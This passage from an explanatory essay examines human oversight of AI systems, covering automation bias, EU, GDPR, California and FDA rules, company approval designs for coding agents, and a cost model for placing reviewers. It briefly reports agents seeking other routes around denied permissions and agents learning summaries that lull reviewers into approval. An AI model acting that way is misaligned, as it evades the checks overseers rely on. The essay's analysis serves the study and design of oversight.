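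Article 14 also says that overseers must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires awareness of the bias but not its prevention. A provider might satisfy this clause with a warning and a training note, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias. The general duty of effective oversight could require more, but regulators and courts haven't settled how much.

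Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act gives the duty concerning automation bias to the wrong company. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers do have to assign competent people to oversight. In the hiring example, the employer decides that the recruiter will handle 200 applicants an hour, and the provider may never learn of it.

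Enforcement is also difficult because, to show that the recruiter deferred to a wrong ranking, a regulator needs to know which applicants the employer should have kept, and often nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's accompanying technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. Those standards could also call for tests with planted errors, which would partly solve the problem because the tester knows the right answer in advance.

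Under the EU AI Act, hiring systems are high-risk whether or not a recruiter confirms each rejection. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only improve work a person has already finished, but not systems that profile people, as applicant rankings usually do. General-purpose coding agents are not among the listed high-risk uses, so the human oversight requirements in Article 14 usually don't cover their approval prompts.

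No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to hiring and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

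### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Explicit consent is one exception, but even then the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision, which gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little.

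In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

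Under the ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the AI's output influences the decision, so a human signature isn't enough to avoid it. By the same reasoning, if the recruiter rejects nearly everyone the AI ranks low, the ranking may count as the decision. But the court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, because a careful recruiter would also usually agree with an accurate ranking.

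### Two exemptions for reviewed software

California's regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes three conditions for a reviewer to count as human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company whose reviewers meet all three avoids the regulations' duties altogether, under what the National Law Review describes as the "human involvement" exception.

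Of the four laws, this one describes the reviewer's duties most concretely. The recruiter, who spends 18 seconds on each application, would struggle to show that they had analysed every ranking alongside the application. Yet even this law sets a standard only for how the reviewer works, so a recruiter who read every file carefully but missed most of the AI's mistakes would still meet it.

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the regulations, rejected the suggestion that companies could avoid them by calling their tools AI. Its board approved the regulations in July 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as their expected effective date. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the regulations.

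Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 the US Congress set four conditions under which clinical software is not a medical device. One of them excludes software that analyses medical images, so an AI that reads mammograms is a device no matter how many radiologists check its readings.

Another condition, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the maker must intend health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether independent review is possible. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the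 Regulator* adds that the FDA links time pressure to automation bias.

This addition is sensible because a doctor with seconds to act can't examine the reasoning behind a recommendation. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, replacing one from 6 January.

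The condition requires that doctors be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but not that they do so. Even doctors who review it may miss errors. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning still followed 30% of its wrong diagnoses.

### Does an oversight rule make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green argued that such rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They let agencies adopt algorithms that would be unacceptable without human oversight, and they shift responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.

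Suppose a welfare agency wants an algorithm to flag benefit fraud, and 20 of every 100 flags are wrong. Few people would let it stop payments by itself, but the plan goes ahead after the agency promises that a caseworker will review every flag. If caseworkers catch 14% of the wrong flags, they prevent about 3 of the 20 mistakes, and about 17 families in every 100 flagged still wrongly lose their benefits.

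Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. According to the summary in the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an agency would first have to justify and evaluate the system, then submit it for democratic review and approval. Under Green's proposal, the agency's justification would include evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

Laux and Ruschemeier agree with much of Green's diagnosis but would strengthen the legal duty with better standards and more research. Keeping the duty has some merit, because without it, someone harmed by an automated decision may find that nobody has the power to reverse that decision. A reviewer who misses most errors in a routine queue can still be useful on appeal, because the person appealing brings information that the system lacked.

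Green's evidence also concerns government algorithms, many of which make predictions that staff then judge. An agent's user must also say what they want done, and no institution can do that in advance for each task. Democratic approval suits a welfare agency better than a company releasing a coding agent. But Green's demand for evidence applies to both. If a product would be too dangerous without human review, the company should have to show that the review works before anyone relies on it.

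### What companies still send to a person

Company policies changed faster than the law in 2026. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April. Fifteen asked people to approve actions as the agent worked, and 16 let people limit what the agent could access. It concluded that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That conclusion was already becoming outdated, because Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to offer automated reviewers that spring.

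By mid-November, Anthropic had made automated review the default on every plan. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to examine the change. A person still handles repeated refusals, and Anthropic advises having a person handle high-stakes production changes too.

Some actions never reach either reviewer for approval. Anthropic designed the automated reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to switch out of automated review or run the command themselves. Administrators can add their own prohibitions, which hold even when an employee asks for the action. They can also set the organisation's default mode or turn automated review off. Garner Health, a customer, made automated review the default for all 550 employees.

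Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts. Its team and enterprise customers who adopted automated review complete about 25% more sets of code changes, though they may just be more active users. If the new default does cause an agent to do 25% more work, harm per action has to fall by 20% to keep total harm the same.

With OpenAI's Auto-review, users handle only the refusals that Codex can't work around, though the company has aimed to have its web-browsing agents ask before making purchases or sending emails. Amazon's coding agent asks a person by default.

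Companies that build their own agents have to decide which steps need human approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how to pause an agent's workflow until a reviewer answers in a separate application. That application holds the credentials needed to resume the work, so the reviewer doesn't need them.

### Train the reviewer or spare them the routine?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents weaken the skills that overseers need. Users who delegate their work get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging it. Companies may worsen this by treating approvals as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, an agent trained on those approvals will learn to write such summaries.

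They propose several remedies:

- **Friction:** Users write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval depends on.
- **Rotation:** Staff take breaks and move between assisted and unassisted work.
- **Training:** Staff practise their job without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is fading.
- **Planted errors:** A reviewer who misses one gets a break or more training.
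- **Separation:** The person who reviews an action doesn't benefit from its approval.

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a more demanding approval screen raised the catch rate but doubled the time per decision. The evidence for training is weaker, since the doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI still followed flawed advice. Bainbridge also recommended regular unassisted practice, but the study of doctors' colonoscopy skills didn't test whether practice restores them. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to rate their staff.

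They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle whether products will become more dangerous. If agents improve faster than users get worse at catching their mistakes, the risk left after review still falls.

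In an interview with The Register, Amazon Security vice-president Eric Brandwine compared approving agents' actions to answering hospital alarms, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He said a new nurse responds to every alarm but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones. Similarly, people repeatedly asked to approve actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

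Brandwine prefers what Amazon calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. That employee answers for what the agent does, even without having approved each step. This should make people think harder about what they let an agent access. But it doesn't detect errors, so to stop bad actions Amazon also uses fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task.

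Amazon still uses human review, though. After the outages on its shopping site, it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The two policies are compatible if the senior engineer reviews the finished change and nobody has to approve each command that went into it.

Finished changes can overwhelm people too, according to Tony Garcia, who runs security and technology at the financial infrastructure company Infineo. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Garcia describes agents that produce dozens of code changes a day, which tempts a reviewer to approve them just to clear the queue. Garcia is building other agents to pick out the changes a person should examine and suggest questions to ask.

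Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved. They note that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves much unsaid, and even a perfect model can't work out a limit that exists only in the user's head. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that reviews it. But they accept that current approval prompts tire people out, and they call for research on combining automated filters with human judgement where it matters most. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reached a related conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They found that users can step in usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control to act in time, so builders and deployers share responsibility for oversight.

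These positions conflict less than they seem to, because friction is practical only when prompts are rare. The screen that worked best for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers would take less than an extra minute for someone who sees three prompts a day. Automating routine approvals is therefore probably the best way to make time for the careful review that Mitchell and colleagues want.

### Who should review three actions

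How should a company decide which actions are routine? Garcia's short answer is to ask "what can be unwound versus what can't". That is a good start, but it leaves out how bad the damage would be and whether the reviewer would notice the problem. All three fit into one calculation. Adding a person after an automated reviewer prevents, on average,

harm prevented per action = p × m × c × s

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, and m is the automated reviewer's miss rate. The person's catch rate, c, covers only the errors the automated reviewer missed. The severity, s, is the cost of recovery plus any remaining damage, so reversible actions have a low s. Adding the person is worthwhile if the harm they prevent exceeds the value of their time and of any safe actions they refuse.

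The figures below are invented, except for the 5% catch rate, which is close to what Anthropic's testers achieved on commands the automated reviewer had missed. The automated reviewer misses 20% of errors in each case.

| | Editing a file | Sending $2,000 | Deleting a production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Damage, including recovery | $5 | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
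| Expected harm without review | $0.05 | $10 | $100,000 |
| With the automated reviewer | $0.01 | $2 | $20,000 |
| With a person who catches 5% of its misses | $0.01 | $1.90 | $19,000 |
| With a person who catches 50% of its misses | Under $0.01 | $1 | $10,000 |

If a person earns $60 an hour and takes 33 seconds per decision, each review costs 55 cents. Approving the file edit individually isn't worthwhile, because even a perfect reviewer would save at most five cents. A person can instead review all the edits together once the agent has finished, provided that version control can restore the file and nothing acts on the edit before then. If saving a settings file immediately changes a live website, the company should treat the edit as a production change.

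Whether to ask a person to review the payment depends on their measured catch rate. A distracted reviewer who catches 5% of the remaining errors saves 10 cents, less than the review costs, while an attentive one who catches 50% saves a dollar. On these figures, an attentive reviewer is worth asking about payments above $1,100, and a distracted one only about payments above $11,000. A company that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate should assume it is low and improve the approval screen before adding more prompts.

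The database is different because even the better pair of reviewers leaves $10,000 of expected harm each time. The company should change the action before deciding who approves it. Suppose it keeps a tested backup that the agent can't delete, which reduces the damage from a wrong deletion to $5,000. Expected harm is then $500 with no reviewer, far less than with two reviewers and no backup. Adding the automated reviewer and the attentive person reduces it to $50.

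The company should also withhold the credentials for deleting the database, so that a person has to carry out the deletion. Brandwine warns that an agent that is denied permission may look for another way to reach the same goal, and reports much better results when Amazon also tells the agent why the action would cause harm. Withholding the credentials protects the database even if the agent ignores that explanation.

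Averages can mislead when one loss would ruin the company. A small business that couldn't survive losing its database shouldn't risk that to save time, even if the chance is low. The calculation also covers only error detection. A person may have to approve an action because the law requires it or because only they know what they want, even if they would catch few mistakes. Garcia, for example, has to sign off on audits personally.

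### Approving a plan

People can say what they want more effectively when reviewing an agent's plan than when approving each step. Suppose an agent has to pay 40 invoices. Approving them one at a time, at 33 seconds each, would take the user 22 minutes. If the agent first listed every recipient and amount, the user could review the list in five minutes and would more easily spot a duplicate or an unfamiliar supplier, because all the payments would be visible together.

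A product can also enforce an approved list exactly. Wang and colleagues observe that a program can check a rule such as "read only files in this folder" without guessing what the user meant. It can likewise check a payment against a list of recipients and amounts, and go back to the user if the agent tries to pay anyone else.

Even after a user approves a plan, the agent may not follow it, so the product has to compare each action with the plan and get fresh approval for any departure. Facts can also change after the user agrees. A plan to move a company's data and then delete the old database may be sound on Friday. If a colleague connects a new service to that database on Monday, the deletion needs another check just before it runs.
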